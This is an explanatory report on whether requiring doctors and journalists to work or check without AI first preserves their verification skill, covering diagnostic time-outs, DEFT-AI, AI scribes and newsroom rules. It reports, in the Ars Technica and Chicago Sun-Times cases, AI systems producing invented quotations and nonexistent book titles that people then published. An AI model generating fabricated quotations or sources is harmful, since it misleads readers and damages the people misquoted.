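# Check-it-yourself steps in AI-assisted clinics and newsrooms: do they keep human verification skill alive?

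## What a check-it-yourself step is and why people propose one

Doctors and journalists now do a good part of their work with artificial intelligence (AI). Some programs mark suspicious areas on medical scans. Large language models (LLMs), such as ChatGPT, are AI systems trained on text that answer questions and draft documents. They suggest diagnoses and write up patient notes for doctors, and pull material out of documents for reporters. A check-it-yourself step is a planned point in a task where the person does part of the work, or checks it, without the AI. Supporters hope that this step will stop errors from reaching patients and readers, and that it will preserve verification skill, the ability to establish by one's own means whether a claim, a finding or an AI's output is correct.

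A check-it-yourself step is one form of friction, which here means any step deliberately added to AI-assisted work to make it slower or more effortful, so that the person thinks. Designers usually try to remove friction, but *Exploring a Behavioral Model of “Positive Friction” in Human-AI Interaction* (2024) collects cases where adding it can help, such as waiting periods that curb impulses and prompts that interrupt habits. It also lists the reminder under ChatGPT's input box to verify information, which is friction but not a check-it-yourself step, because users can read it without checking anything.

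### A diagnosis and a quotation

In an invented but ordinary case, a resident (a doctor in specialist training) sees a young man whose asthma treatment has not helped after a month. Working with the AI alone, she types his history into an LLM and gets back a tidy plan for stronger asthma treatment, based on the diagnosis already in the history. The plan reads well, and she signs it.

If an unaided step is added, the resident writes down the diagnosis she thinks most likely, the fact that fits it worst, and one dangerous alternative before she opens the LLM. The fact that fits worst is the failed treatment, so she asks whether the man has asthma at all. *Delayed diagnosis of selected thoracic and mediastinal conditions in young adults*, a 2026 review, recommends asking that question at exactly this point. She orders a chest X-ray and then reads the LLM's answer beside her own. She may still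 be wrong, and the LLM might have suggested the X-ray anyway, but she now has her own judgment on record to compare with the LLM's. This is an AI-second workflow, in which the person records a judgment before seeing the AI's. An AI-first workflow reverses the order. *From Tool to Teammate*, a randomized trial with 70 clinicians, uses these names for the two workflows it tested.

In February 2026 the technology site Ars Technica ran a story about Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer who helps maintain a widely used programming library. The reporter, Benj Edwards, wanted word-for-word passages from Shambaugh's blog. According to his statement, which appears in Aftermath's *Story About AI (Being Mean) Gets Pulled Because Journalist Used AI*, an AI extraction tool would not process the post, so he pasted the text into ChatGPT to find out why and got paraphrases that he mistook for quotations. 404 Media's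 *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article* reported that one of them had Shambaugh warning that "the boundary between human intent and machine output will grow harder to trace". That sentence does not appear in the blog. Ars Technica withdrew the story.

The unaided step here would have been to open the blog post and search it for each quoted sentence. The post was a couple of pages long, so this would have taken minutes, and a search that found nothing would have shown that the quotation wasn't in the post.

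That certainty is the main difference between the two cases. The reporter has an original to compare with, and anyone who can read can make the comparison, but the resident has only her own ability to diagnose. If that ability weakens, so does her check. *AI as Teammate* (Tsim, Gutoreva and colleagues, 2026) includes an educator's account of what a weak check looks like, in which a second-year resident had a "flawless" AI-generated note but struggled to explain the reasoning in it.

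### Three aims that people run together

Edwards knew how to check a quotation but, feverish and in a hurry, did not do it. A check-it-yourself step would have served only to catch the AI's error that day. Such a step addresses automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny, which leads to overreliance, or following AI advice when it is wrong. *Educational Strategies for Clinical Supervision of Artificial Intelligence Use* (Abdulnour, Gin and Boscardin, 2025) cites a study in which more than a third of advanced medical students missed wrong LLM answers to clinical scenarios. The students had the AI's answers in front of them, so the figure does not measure what they could do without AI.

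A different aim is to prevent deskilling, in which a trained person loses a skill through disuse. To detect deskilling, researchers have to measure unaided performance, or how well the person does the task with no AI available.

Trainees have little skill to lose, but they may never acquire it if AI does the work during their training, a failure called never-skilling. Natali, Marconi and colleagues (2025) call it "upskilling inhibition" in *AI-induced Deskilling in Medicine*. They explain that novices learn by working through increasingly hard cases under supervision, and that an AI that supplies the solutions takes away the struggle that teaches them. Abdulnour and colleagues add "mis-skilling", in which AI errors reinforce wrong habits. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* points out that doctors can pick up such habits at any career stage.

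Macnamara, Berber and colleagues (2024), in *Does using artificial intelligence assistance accelerate skill decay and hinder skill development*, separate catching errors from having skill by taking the AI away. Automation bias then disappears because there is nothing left to defer to, while lost skill becomes visible only at that point. They also imagine an experiment in which learners are randomly assigned to practise a task with or without a strong AI assistant. They expect the assisted group to improve faster and score higher during practice, but to do worse than the unassisted group once the assistant is gone. They did not run the experiment, but their prediction shows why a study that measures accuracy only while the AI is on cannot show whether anyone learned anything.

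In practice, a step can also achieve one aim without the other. Searching a blog for a quotation catches an error but teaches the reporter almost nothing. A radiologist who spends Friday afternoons reading scans without AI may stay sharp, but this does not catch the errors in scans she read with AI earlier in the week.

### How a skill fades

Skills decline when people stop using them, and Macnamara and colleagues report that the decline is steeper for tasks that depend on thinking than for mainly physical ones. People lose skill even when a machine takes over only some parts of a task.

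The clearest example comes from aviation. Macnamara and colleagues describe a study of pilots who had learned to fly by hand and then spent most of their careers relying on autopilot for much of their flying. When tested on manual flying, their skills at scanning instruments and handling the controls were rusty but largely intact. Their thinking had declined far more, and they had trouble keeping track of where the aircraft was and what came next, making planned changes to the route, and recognising failed instruments. In response to a rise in near misses and other signs of decline, the US Federal Aviation Administration now recommends that pilots periodically fly by hand.

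*Ontological deskilling* (Germenis, 2026) reviews accounts of deskilling in medicine that describe much the same process. A clinician who delegates a task does it less often and gets less correction. If she diagnoses pneumonia herself and learns the next day that it was heart failure, she can study her own mistake, but if she approved the AI's diagnosis of pneumonia, she learns mostly that the AI was wrong. Her job also shifts from doing the task to supervising it. Natali and colleagues describe physicians who now validate recommendations instead of making diagnoses themselves. This work still draws on their diagnostic knowledge but gives them little practice at diagnosing.

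Cognitive offloading, which means handing mental work to an outside aid, is not always harmful. Abdulnour and colleagues recommend it for rote tasks because it frees working memory for harder ones. They worry about clinicians who offload the clinical reasoning itself.

It is less certain how far the lesson from autopilots applies to AI. Macnamara and colleagues argue that the loss of skill should be greater with AI, because an autopilot follows fixed rules while an AI assistant takes over part of the expert's judgment. But that is an inference, and in 2024 they knew of no research on how AI assistants affect their users' skill. The systematic part of Natali and colleagues' review found 22 papers on deskilling through medical AI, of which six were interview studies and the rest were reviews, essays and opinion pieces. Direct measurement has only begun. *The unintended negative consequences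 of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* describes a Polish colonoscopy study in which doctors' unassisted detection rate for adenomas (growths that can turn cancerous) fell from 28% to 22% after they had worked with AI. Natali and colleagues also say that AI may instead build skill, because it can serve as a tutor and because overseeing it may demand new skills.

### Why the loss can go unnoticed

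Macnamara and colleagues expect a surgeon who operates with an AI assistant to feel as sharp as ever, even though she no longer practices some of the thinking the work requires. Unlike someone who gives up the piano, she is still doing the task, and her operations still succeed. The change stays hidden until the AI is down, makes a mistake, or has to handle a disease that was not in its training data.

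Learners have a further problem because they have never experienced doing the task alone. Macnamara and colleagues warn of illusions of understanding, in which a learner may believe that she understands an explanation more deeply than she does, or that the options on the screen are the only ones.

People judged their own performance poorly even before AI. Tsim and colleagues cite a 2019 study of 157 first-year medical students working through simulated patients, in which 95 to 98% overestimated how well they did. They also cite recent work in which people who relied more on AI got worse at detecting its errors but stayed just as confident. People also misjudge how reliable automated systems are. Macnamara and colleagues summarise older research on automation in which, for people under heavy workload, a system's help began to do more harm than good when its accuracy fell below about 70%. Some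 users still relied on systems so poor that they would have done better alone. Asking professionals whether their skills have declined is therefore not much use, and somebody has to test them with the AI off.

### From diagnostic time-outs to interface design

The idea of making experts stop and think is older than current AI systems. Pat Croskerry of Dalhousie University in Canada described it for emergency doctors in *Cognitive forcing strategies in clinical decisionmaking* (2003). He attributed most diagnostic errors in the emergency department to errors in thinking, and argued that doctors can learn to interrupt them. A cognitive forcing strategy is a rule that a doctor deliberately applies to interrupt automatic reasoning. Some of these rules are universal or generic, and others guard against one known pitfall. The diagnostic time-out, a pause to look for bias, is closely related. *Managing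 Interruptions to Improve Diagnostic Decision-Making* describes one technique for using the pause, in which the doctor imagines a future where the current diagnosis has turned out to be wrong.

Ten years later, Croskerry, Singhal and Mamede (2013), in *Cognitive debiasing 2*, extended the idea to cover the workplace as well as the doctor's own thinking. Their forcing functions range from nudges to absolute constraints, such as removing concentrated potassium from hospital wards so that nobody can give it by mistake. They also list "exposure control", in which some emergency physicians do not read the nurse's notes until they have assessed the patient, so that the nurse's view cannot influence their own. Croskerry and his colleagues knew of no published examples.

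The evidence for this tradition was thin and still is. In the studies covered by *Review of the Basics of Cognitive Error in Emergency Medicine* (2020), telling doctors to slow down took more time and did not make their diagnoses more accurate. *Clinical Reasoning, Pathophysiology, and Artificial Intelligence in Critical Care* (2026) reports that no controlled trial has shown that pauses improve diagnosis.

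Interface designers took up the idea anyway, to keep people from accepting bad AI advice. They had expected explanations to help people notice when the advice was bad, but experimental results were repeatedly disappointing. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) proposed that people rarely study each explanation and instead form a general impression of how good the AI is. The paper's remedy was the cognitive forcing function, a design feature that makes people reason before accepting an answer. In the paper's online experiment, this reduced overreliance while the AI was present.

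Although the AI-second workflow borrows from the time-out, which makes a doctor doubt her first impression, its method comes from exposure control. It asks her to form a first impression before the AI can influence her. It therefore has the problem that first worried Croskerry, because a doctor who has written down a hasty answer may defend it against a correct answer from the AI.

### Kinds of friction

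The forms of friction now on offer differ in what they ask of the person, and not all of them are check-it-yourself steps.

| Kind of friction | What happens | Aim | Check-it-yourself step? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Required first answer | The person records a judgment before the AI's appears | Catching errors; supporters also expect it to keep or build skill | Yes |
| Enforced wait | The AI's answer appears after a delay | Catching errors | No, unless the person works on the problem meanwhile |
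| Written justification | The person gives reasons for a decision | Catching errors; in training, building skill | Only if the person has looked at the evidence |
| Withheld or partial help | The answer stays hidden until the person asks, or the AI gives a hint in its place | Catching errors; with hints, building skill | Yes, for the part the person does alone |
| Scheduled work without AI | The person does whole cases alone at set times | Keeping skill; in training, building it | Yes |

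Buçinca and colleagues built three such steps. One required a first answer, which the user could revise after seeing the AI's. Another showed the message "AI is processing the image" for 30 seconds. The least demanding hid the AI's suggestion behind a button. Of the three, there is the least reason to expect the delay to preserve skill, because a user can wait 30 seconds without thinking about the problem. The button is nearly as easy to get past, since the user can press it immediately.

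Requiring a written justification works by making people accountable for their answers. Croskerry and colleagues cite research in which people who knew they would have to justify their answers did better than people who thought their answers were anonymous. In a teaching hospital, trainees can give the justification aloud. Ochsner's *Teaching Medicine in the Age of AI*, a set of slides for supervising doctors, advises them to probe the trainee's own reasoning and separate it from the machine's output. But an LLM can write a justification as easily as it writes a diagnosis, so the exercise depends on someone asking a follow-up question.

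In scheduled work without AI, clinicians handle some cases without AI, much as pilots fly some landing approaches by hand. This is the only kind of step in the table that doesn't change the AI-assisted work.

Professionals who accept that AI may erode skills disagree about the remedy. Some want people to do the work themselves before consulting the AI. Others would leave live work unchanged and maintain skills through separate practice. Some would redesign the AI to give more coaching and fewer answers, and others would let some skills go because they think a reliable enough machine makes them unnecessary.

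## Work first, consult AI second: the proposal and its use in teaching hospitals

In AAMCNews' *Could using AI erode a doctor's ability to think?*, Arthur Lazarus, an adjunct professor of psychiatry at Temple University, advises all doctors to "do the work first, consult AI second." His rule would make the AI-second workflow routine in patient care and add some time to every case. Its supporters, most of whom train doctors, have several reasons for accepting the delay.

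### Why do it on live cases

In *AI-induced deskilling in orthopedic surgery*, Vaishya and Vaish (2026), orthopaedic surgeons in New Delhi, describe a resident who has to plan treatment for a complicated fracture near a joint. Traditionally, she reads the images, examines the patient, weighs the treatments and proposes a plan, which the senior surgeon then challenges. If an AI first gives her the fracture type, the relevant anatomy and the ways to fix the bone, she may become very good at verifying answers without learning to produce them. Vaishya and Vaish argue that expertise comes from repeatedly making independent decisions with incomplete information. Hospital work involves many such decisions, often about patients who don't match the textbook.

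The effort can also help the patient being treated. Robert Wachter, who chairs the department of medicine at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF), recalls in AAMCNews' *Artificial intelligence in medical education* that typing his own notes sometimes reminded him of a question he had forgotten to ask.

Working first also stops the AI from framing the problem. An experienced surgeon can test a recommendation against years of cases, but Vaishya and Vaish worry that a trainee will use the recommendation as her framework. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* (Liu, Han and colleagues, 2026) cites a simulated diagnostic study of 223 healthcare professionals in which correct AI advice made accurate decisions far more likely, while wrong advice pushed accuracy below the baseline. That study measured performance with the AI present. It supports the worry about anchoring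 (sticking too closely to the first answer one sees), but it doesn't establish that writing down an answer first prevents it. *When AI Becomes the First Consultant*, published in October 2026, recommends a "reasoning-first" pathway for learners but describes the proposal as conceptual and not experimentally validated.

The last reason for having trainees commit to an answer before consulting AI is that it gives the supervisor their own answer to assess. Wachter says he usually has no time to watch a student interview a patient, so he judges the student by how she presents the case afterwards, which he calls an imperfect proxy. If an AI has shaped the presentation, the proxy gets worse because he can no longer tell whose reasoning he is hearing. Vaishya and Vaish add that a trainee who disagrees with the AI for good reasons may be more competent than one who agrees correctly without knowing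 why. A supervisor who sees only the final plan would miss this difference.

Wachter ties these reasons to verification skill. He believes professionals have to be decent at a task without AI to work well with it. He does not oppose AI; he calls the present state of American health care "immoral" and says relying on that system is also a decision. But he thinks the right choice for a practising doctor may be wrong for a trainee, who should write her own notes and list of possible diagnoses before an AI supplies either. For practising doctors he suggests a lighter check, in which the program occasionally prompts the doctor for an opinion before showing its answer. Lazarus applies his rule to everybody, because even skilled physicians can grow complacent and miss an AI's mistake.

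The argument is stronger for trainees, who have the most to learn and already work under supervision. It also depends on how seriously people take the first step. A resident who types a one-line guess just to see the AI's answer gets very little practice. The AI's answer is only another opinion, and a resident who abandons a correct diagnosis to match it learns something false, so she needs someone to tell her which answer was better.

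### DEFT-AI, step by step

The best-known method for that conversation is DEFT-AI, which Abdulnour and colleagues published in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in August 2025. The letters stand for diagnosis, evidence, feedback, teaching and AI recommendation. The method extends an existing teaching model called DEFT and draws on the Socratic method of teaching through questions, according to *Educational Strategies for Supervision of AI Use*, a summary of the article. Many trainees handle LLMs more easily than their supervisors do, so Abdulnour and colleagues present the conversation as one in which both people learn.

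The proposal is meant for "AI interactions", moments when a clinician receives a judgment from an AI that she cannot fully retrace. Accepting that judgment takes a "leap of faith", and the supervisor should teach trainees to notice these moments and stop. The supervisor then works through five steps, shown here in the case of the young man whose asthma treatment had failed.

1. Diagnosis. The supervisor asks the resident to reason aloud before she reveals what the AI said. She names the diagnosis she thinks most likely and the alternatives. The supervisor then asks what she typed into the LLM and whether its answer changed her mind.
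2. Evidence. The supervisor asks what supports her conclusion, and then asks similar questions about the AI: how it might have reached its answer, and where it is known to be weak. Here the resident might realise that she had given the LLM "asthma" as an established fact.
3. Feedback. The supervisor helps her identify gaps in her medical knowledge, possible biases, and problems in how she used the tool.
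4. Teaching. The supervisor fills those gaps. In this case that could mean going over conditions that resemble asthma, and showing her how to write a prompt that leaves the diagnosis open.
5. AI recommendation. The supervisor tells her how she may use AI for such tasks in future, from supervised practice to independent use in which she monitors herself.

For the last step, Abdulnour and colleagues distinguish two styles of working with AI. A "centaur" gives the AI well-defined jobs, such as summarising notes, and keeps the diagnosis for herself. A "cyborg" works with the AI on every part of the task, prompting and correcting as she goes. They prefer the centaur style for high-risk tasks and warn that the cyborg style carries a high risk of deskilling. In either style, they want trainees to "verify and trust", which means independently finding and weighing the evidence, and comparing the AI's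 conclusion with their own before accepting it.

Accounts of DEFT-AI differ on when trainees must do their own reasoning. Liu and colleagues describe supervisors who require trainees to state their independent reasoning before reviewing the AI's recommendations. But a supervisor can ask about prompts and changes of mind only after the trainee has used the AI. *Teaching Fellows About AI* (2026), a handout from the American allergists' society (AAAAI), presents the method as something to do "when fellows use AI". In its first step, the fellow explains both her reasoning and which tools and prompts she used.

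If the resident consulted the LLM an hour before the conversation, what she tells her supervisor is a reconstruction that the LLM may have shaped. Her supervisor can still find out whether she understands the diagnosis and can defend it, but she has missed the practice of producing it herself and the protection against anchoring. To get both, she would have to write down her answer before opening the LLM, and her supervisor would need a way to know that she had.

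Teachers have taken up the method quickly. Besides the allergists' handout, UCSF, where Boscardin works, has a teaching session called *Diagnosis, Evidence, Feedback and Teaching (DEFT) AI*. *The arc of uncertainty across clinicians' interactions with AI*, from November 2026, offers supervisors similar questions for each stage of a trainee's AI use, starting with why she consulted it. But the original article is a review that proposes the method, and neither the allergists' society nor UCSF gives results for trainees taught this way.

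### Rules for students and designs for software

Youngjin Cho, who teaches biochemistry and immunology at the University of Georgia School of Medicine, told AAMCNews that over the past two years students with a question have begun going straight to ChatGPT, Google's AI summaries or OpenEvidence, an AI tool that answers medical questions from journal articles. Cho concedes that OpenEvidence gives good summaries with references. The worry is that students no longer learn to reason alone, find the right sources or judge what they find. Cho advises teachers to have students use their brains first and check AI second, teach them to criticise what the AI produces, and make them reflect on whether using it helped them learn.

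To make students work before consulting AI, Rohini Ganjoo of George Washington University sometimes has them solve problems in class with their laptops closed. At the University of Missouri, a committee reworking the medical curriculum considered a different exercise, in which students work out which parts of an AI's output are accurate and which it made up. This would give them practice at catching errors, but not the practice Cho wants, because they start from the AI's answer.

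Vaishya and Vaish propose using the same order in case conferences, trauma assessments and operative planning. Trainees would first form their own assessment, then see the AI's, and then have to answer "What did the AI add, and where might the AI be wrong?" Vaishya and Vaish would also periodically assess trainees without AI. Their article is an editorial, and they have not tested the scheme.

A rule of this kind is easy to break when the ward is busy, which is a reason to build the order into the software. Wachter would like tools for trainees that ask for the trainee's answer and only then criticise it. Federico Cabitza and Chiara Natali, of the University of Milano-Bicocca, have developed a wider range of such designs under the name "frictional AI". La Rosa and Beretta, in *Frictional AI in Joint Cognitive Systems*, use a classification by Cabitza, Natali and others that has four kinds:

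- In cautious designs, the program shows several possible answers with a confidence score for each, or declines to answer when the problem is too hard.
- In judicial designs, one or more programs defend different or opposing answers, and the user has to judge between them.
- In comparative designs, the program shows the past cases that most resemble each possible answer.
- In adjunct designs, the user has a chance to think before the AI's answer appears. The three steps that Buçinca and colleagues built are of this kind.

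Only the adjunct designs have the user think before seeing the AI's output. The other designs make it harder to accept an answer passively, but the user still starts from material the AI has chosen. These designs might therefore help her catch errors without giving her much practice at working alone.

La Rosa and Beretta also see drawbacks. Making people think first may be useless or even harmful when time is short, as it can be in a clinic, and showing similar cases may suit expert clinicians better. A cautious program's confidence estimates can be wrong. Too much friction frustrates people, and they can get so used to it that they stop noticing. Researchers have mostly tested these designs with one person and one program under controlled conditions, and La Rosa and Beretta found too little data from real-world use to offer concrete design patterns.

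Zhai (2026), in *From digital servitude to AI residents*, would use friction more sparingly, adding it only at high-risk points and having the AI prepare routine, low-risk work for the clinician to review. This would spare clinicians a lot of delay but remove most of the practice, because trainees would work unaided only on high-risk decisions, without first learning from easier cases.

### AI scribes and the first draft of the note

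The disagreement is most practical over AI scribes, which listen to a consultation and draft the clinical note. Senior doctors may be glad to hand over the typing, but ICENet's *The Listening Machine* (2026), by a clinician-educator, argues that learners lose more, because writing a note makes them pull the information together, make an assessment and justify a plan. Some scribes now draft the medical reasoning as well as the patient's history.

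Residents have strong reasons to want AI scribes. Raka, Van Deusen and Wiberg (2026), in *From authoring to editing*, report that in an evaluation of 8,581 clinicians at five academic health centres, those who adopted a scribe saved an average of 13 minutes in the electronic record for every eight hours of scheduled time. Resident physicians saved 94 minutes. In a separate pilot with 47 trainees at Yale, mental workload scores fell from 56.3 to 43.3 after two months. These figures don't measure whether the trainees were still learning to reason.

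At one internal medicine residency, 48 residents used an AI scribe for nearly 1,000 notes over six months. In February 2026, Abernathy and colleagues published seven "guardrails" based on the experience in the *Journal of General Internal Medicine*. According to AUPO's *Integrating AI Scribes into Medical Education* (2026), a summary for teachers of ophthalmology, these include requiring residents to master note-writing before they get a scribe, having them edit every draft, and using consultation transcripts to give them feedback. The guardrails are recommendations, and nobody has yet compared residents who follow them with residents who don't.

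A resident who must show that she can write a good note before using an AI scribe has to learn the skill unaided. If she is then required to edit the scribe's drafts, she is working AI-first. Raka and colleagues point to the "generation effect", in which people learn information better when they produce it than when they review it. Editing may also be a weaker check than it looks. In comparisons of AI notes with doctors' own, the most common error was omission, and nothing in a fluent draft shows what is missing. A resident who has written even a short note of her own has something to compare the draft with.

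*Re-Centering Clinical Documentation in the Age of AI Scribes* proposes the same entry requirement, giving learners a scribe only after supervisors have seen them document independently. In the AMA's *Resident physicians are using health AI tools. Now what?*, Bruce Levy of the Geisinger College of Health Sciences raises the idea as a question his institution is still discussing. Raka and colleagues would have trainees write notes mostly by hand early in training, then write notes with the AI off at regular intervals until residency ends. They say nobody knows when a trainee is ready to switch or what level of skill should count as ready.

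A Yale study comes closest to testing the write-first approach. *Impact of an Ambient AI Scribe* (Talwalkar, 2026) describes an end-of-year exam in May 2025 in which all 104 first-year medical students interviewed and examined an actor playing a patient, then wrote a note. The AI scribe produced its own note from the recording. Forty-seven students volunteered to read the scribe's note after submitting theirs and to write a revised "hybrid" version. Fourth-year students scored the notes on ten elements without knowing which kind they were reading.

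The AI made little difference. The largest change was a decline in scores for the "chief complaint", the short statement of why the patient has come. The marking scheme required it to include how long the symptoms had lasted, but only 8 of the 47 AI notes gave the duration there. The share of chief complaints rated unacceptable rose from 6% to 15%, so some students seem to have copied the omission into notes that had been better before. Nine of the 12 weakest writers improved, but most of the strongest got worse. Very low or very high scores often move towards the middle on a second marking anyway, so the AI may not have caused the improvement.

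Talwalkar and his colleagues suggest that the AI had so little effect because the students had already formed their own judgments. That is plausible, but no group of students began from the AI's draft, so we cannot separate the effect of writing first from the effect of the tool. Students could also use any resources they liked for the first note, so it was not strictly unaided. The scores are for notes written with the AI's version at hand, and nobody tested later whether the students had become better or worse at writing notes alone.

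The Yale team has since gone further and, according to JMIR's *AI Scribes in Med Ed*, is building teaching scribes that leave out the assessment and the plan. Trainees get help recording what the patient said but have to work out the diagnosis themselves. This saves them some typing while they still do the part of the note that requires the most reasoning unaided.

### What schools and hospitals require

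Few medical schools have set a rule yet. Raka and colleagues reviewed the public materials of the 25 American medical schools with the most federal research funding. By May 2026, 13 showed some interest in teaching about AI, two had made it part of the core curriculum and two were running pilots. None of the curricula they found covered AI scribes.

Western Michigan University's medical school (WMed) has an AI policy for trainees, *Residents and Fellows*. Residents should use AI under the guidance of supervising faculty when it contributes to a clinical decision, and must not use it as a substitute for independent clinical reasoning. They may also have to demonstrate competence before they use some tools alone, but this mainly means knowing what the tool can do, where it fails and how to interpret its output. The policy does not require anyone to make a diagnosis without AI, so a resident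 who reads the AI's answer first and then thinks it over critically has not broken it.

Dyrda (2026), in *The AI blind spot reckoning in academic medicine*, reports that Banner Health, a hospital system based in Arizona, scrutinises every AI tool before it reaches trainees, and that its president of academic delivery warns that AI may be quietly eroding clinical skills. Screening controls which tools residents can open, but getting them to think before they open one requires a separate rule.

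Another Banner executive, Dr. Bessel, describes something closer to a check-it-yourself step. In Becker's Hospital Review's *Banner Health bears down on strategy amid uncertainty*, she discusses AI that pulls important facts from patients' records, and says that clinicians must still do some parts themselves, such as going back to the original pathology report. Like searching a blog post for a quotation, this check can catch an error in the AI's summary but gives the clinician little practice at making a diagnosis.

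In October, Diaz (2026) reported in *Hospitals face a new AI dilemma* that hospitals were introducing safeguards to preserve doctors' skills and independent judgment. Some hospitals are still deciding what to protect. In November, Tanner (2026) reported in *Will AI make doctors better—or make them less skilled?* that Eric Poon, the chief health information officer of Duke Health, was asking at a conference which skills clinicians need to retain. Poon said that when the AI is unavailable, "everybody is uncomfortable".

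| Practice | Does the person work before seeing the AI's answer? | How far it has got | What anyone has measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| DEFT-AI | Yes in some accounts, but supervisors can also use it afterwards | Proposed; teachers' materials exist | No results reported |
| Cho's "brain first" guidance | Yes | Written as guidance for teachers | No results reported |
| Closed-laptop problems at George Washington | Yes | One teacher uses them sometimes | No results reported |
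| Scribe guardrails | Yes, until the resident qualifies for a scribe | Proposed after a residency pilot | No test of their effect on skill |
| Yale's write-first notes | Yes | Evaluated once | Quality of notes with the AI present |
| Frictional AI | Only in adjunct designs | Proposed; mostly controlled experiments | Little from real-world use |
| Western Michigan's policy | The policy sets no order | Adopted | No results reported |
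| Banner's screening of tools | Screening alone sets no order | Adopted | No results reported |

None of these hospitals and schools has published figures on whether its trainees became better or worse at working without AI. In October 2026 Raka and colleagues knew of no study that had measured whether trainees catch the errors in AI-written notes, or whether they still develop the reasoning that writing notes used to teach. They doubt that ordinary clinical use will answer these questions, because hospitals don't have matched groups to compare and can't plant errors in real patients' records. They propose simulation centres instead, where teachers could give trainees the same encounters, train some with an AI scribe, and then test how well they all write a note without AI.

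## Checking by hand in newsrooms: rules, failures and what they are for

Journalists checked claims by hand long before AI, and most newsroom AI rules require them to keep doing it. A newsroom can have such a rule to keep errors out of print or to keep its staff able to verify. If it cares only about errors, it can drop the human check once software catches more of them than people do, but if it wants to preserve the skill, its staff would need to keep checking.

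### How a reporter checks something unaided

The method depends on what the reporter is checking.

- A claim: She works out exactly what it asserts, traces it to whoever made it first, and asks how that person could know. Then she looks for a record, or for a second source who did not get the claim from the first. If a councillor announces that burglaries have doubled, she needs the police figures, the two years he is comparing, and an answer on whether the police changed their way of counting.
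- A quotation: She finds the words in the recording or the original text, and reads what comes before and after in case the context changes their meaning.
- A document: She asks who supplied it and how they got it, compares its names, dates and format with genuine documents of the same kind, and asks the supposed author whether it is real.
- An image: In 2023 Barrett, in *Standards around generative AI*, told journalists at the Associated Press (AP), the American news agency, to look for the original source, run a reverse image search (which finds other copies online) and see whether trusted outlets had similar reports.

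Barrett also told them to treat anything an AI produces as "unvetted source material", which puts it on the same level as a tip from a stranger.

AI tools now do some of the work around these checks. AP's rules, revised in July 2026, let its journalists use AI for early research, transcription, translation and document summaries, according to MediaPost's *AP Revises Its AI Newsroom Guidelines* (2026). A reporter who doubts a transcript can play the recording, but a summary is riskier because, as with AI-written patient notes, the reader can't see what it leaves out.

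Fact-checking has been harder to hand over to AI. In *How to Develop AI Guidelines* (2026), a set of interviews by the Columbia Journalism Review, Eileen O'Reilly of the news site Axios describes an AI tool that tidies reporters' copy. She would like it to check facts too, but in tests it misses some errors and flags some correct statements as wrong. She says Axios is getting much closer to a good fact-checking tool.

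### What the rules require

AP's revised rules bar AI from replacing original reporting, source verification, fact-checking or editorial judgement, and require a journalist to review everything the AI produces. Oregon's public broadcaster, OPB, requires journalists and editors to review, verify and approve all AI-assisted material before publication. Bloomberg's head of editorial standards told CJR that Bloomberg publishes nothing without human oversight, and that every journalist is responsible for every word they publish.

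Other rules restrict the use of AI in writing. Arab News' *NYT warns freelancers over AI use following string of accidents* (2026) reported that the New York Times bars freelancers from using generative AI to draft, edit or rephrase their copy, while staff journalists have separate guidelines and approved tools. The Austin Chronicle (2026) goes further by barring its editorial staff from using AI to write stories or headlines, or to brainstorm.

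The rules are often vague about what a check involves. "Reviewing" an AI summary could mean reading it to see whether it sounds right or opening the document it summarizes. Only the second would expose an invented quotation. OPB's rule requires human fact-checking but does not specify what the checker must compare the material with. Poynter's *Template for a public newsroom generative AI policy* (2025) commits journalists only to "strive to verify" AI-made material. It also allows chatbots to answer readers without prior human review, provided the newsroom builds in safeguards and monitors them.

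AP's earlier rule on translation is more concrete. According to America's Newspapers' *AP updates guidance on generative AI standards*, the AI translates a story that an AP journalist has written in English, and a member of the Spanish-language staff edits the result. The editor can compare the translation with the original and has to use her own Spanish to judge it.

This vagueness is common. A research review by CNTI (2026), a centre that studies news and technology, found that newsroom policies on new technology tend to stress principles and values but often lack practical guidance. Some news executives prefer this. Tav Klitgaard, who runs the Danish outlet Zetland, told CJR that detailed rules go out of date quickly while principles last. He also doubts anyone ever looks at Zetland's policy, and relies on the staff's shared ethics instead.

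| Newsroom | What the rule requires | Must the checker go back to the original? | Would following it keep verification in practice? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AP, 2026 | People verify sources and facts; a journalist reviews all AI output | Implied by the rule on source verification | Yes, if journalists do the verifying themselves |
| OPB | Journalists and editors verify and approve AI-assisted material | Not specified | Partly, because they start from the AI's version |
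| Bloomberg | Human oversight of everything published | Not specified | Depends on what the overseer does |
| New York Times, freelancers | No AI drafting, editing or rephrasing | The ban concerns writing | It preserves practice at writing more than at checking |
| The Austin Chronicle | No AI writing or brainstorming by editorial staff | The ban concerns writing | It preserves practice at writing more than at checking |

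The reasons editors give for their rules concern the published work. Quanta Magazine's *AI Editorial Policy* warns that generative AI could harm the accuracy of science journalism, the magazine's credibility and its relationship with readers. Bloomberg cites similar principles of transparency, accountability and authenticity. AP's rule may keep its reporters in practice at verification, but only as a by-product, and that benefit would end if AP decided that software could verify sources.

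### What newsrooms train people to do

If a newsroom wanted to preserve verification skill, its training would probably reflect that aim. Reuters requires everyone to take an updated AI course each year that covers its policies, the available tools and how colleagues use them. The Wall Street Journal has held lunches where staff show how they use AI for reporting, fact-finding and editing. The Swedish newspaper Aftonbladet began by training all its journalists to write prompts. The training in these three examples, all from CJR's interviews, mainly teaches people to use AI well and within the rules.

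The Journal also planned to train staff in the summer of 2026 to detect AI-generated images. This is a new verification skill, and it is unclear from the interview whether staff would learn to spot fakes by eye or with software.

None of these newsrooms has documented a drill, a test or a period of AI-free work meant to keep its journalists able to verify. By contrast, one proposal would have medical residents write notes with the AI off at regular intervals, and pilots are advised to fly by hand periodically. CJR condensed its interviews, so some newsrooms may run exercises that don't appear in the published versions. The Austin Chronicle's staff work without AI, but that doesn't ensure they verify claims, because a reporter can write every word herself and still copy a false statement from a press release.

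### The summer reading list

On 18 May 2025, the Chicago Sun-Times published "Heat Index", a supplement about summer activities. Its reading list included *The Last Algorithm* by Andy Weir and *Nightshade Market* by Min Jin Lee. Both authors are real, but neither wrote the book listed under their name. The freelance writer, Marco Buscaglia, had used AI for his research without checking the results, and said that more than half of the titles were fake (Bauder, 2025, *Newspaper fires writer who used AI to create a summer reading list*).

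The missing check, looking up each title in a library or publisher's catalogue, takes a minute or two per book and no special training. Buscaglia said in Axios' *Sun-Times fallout* (2025), "I can't believe I missed it because it's so obvious."

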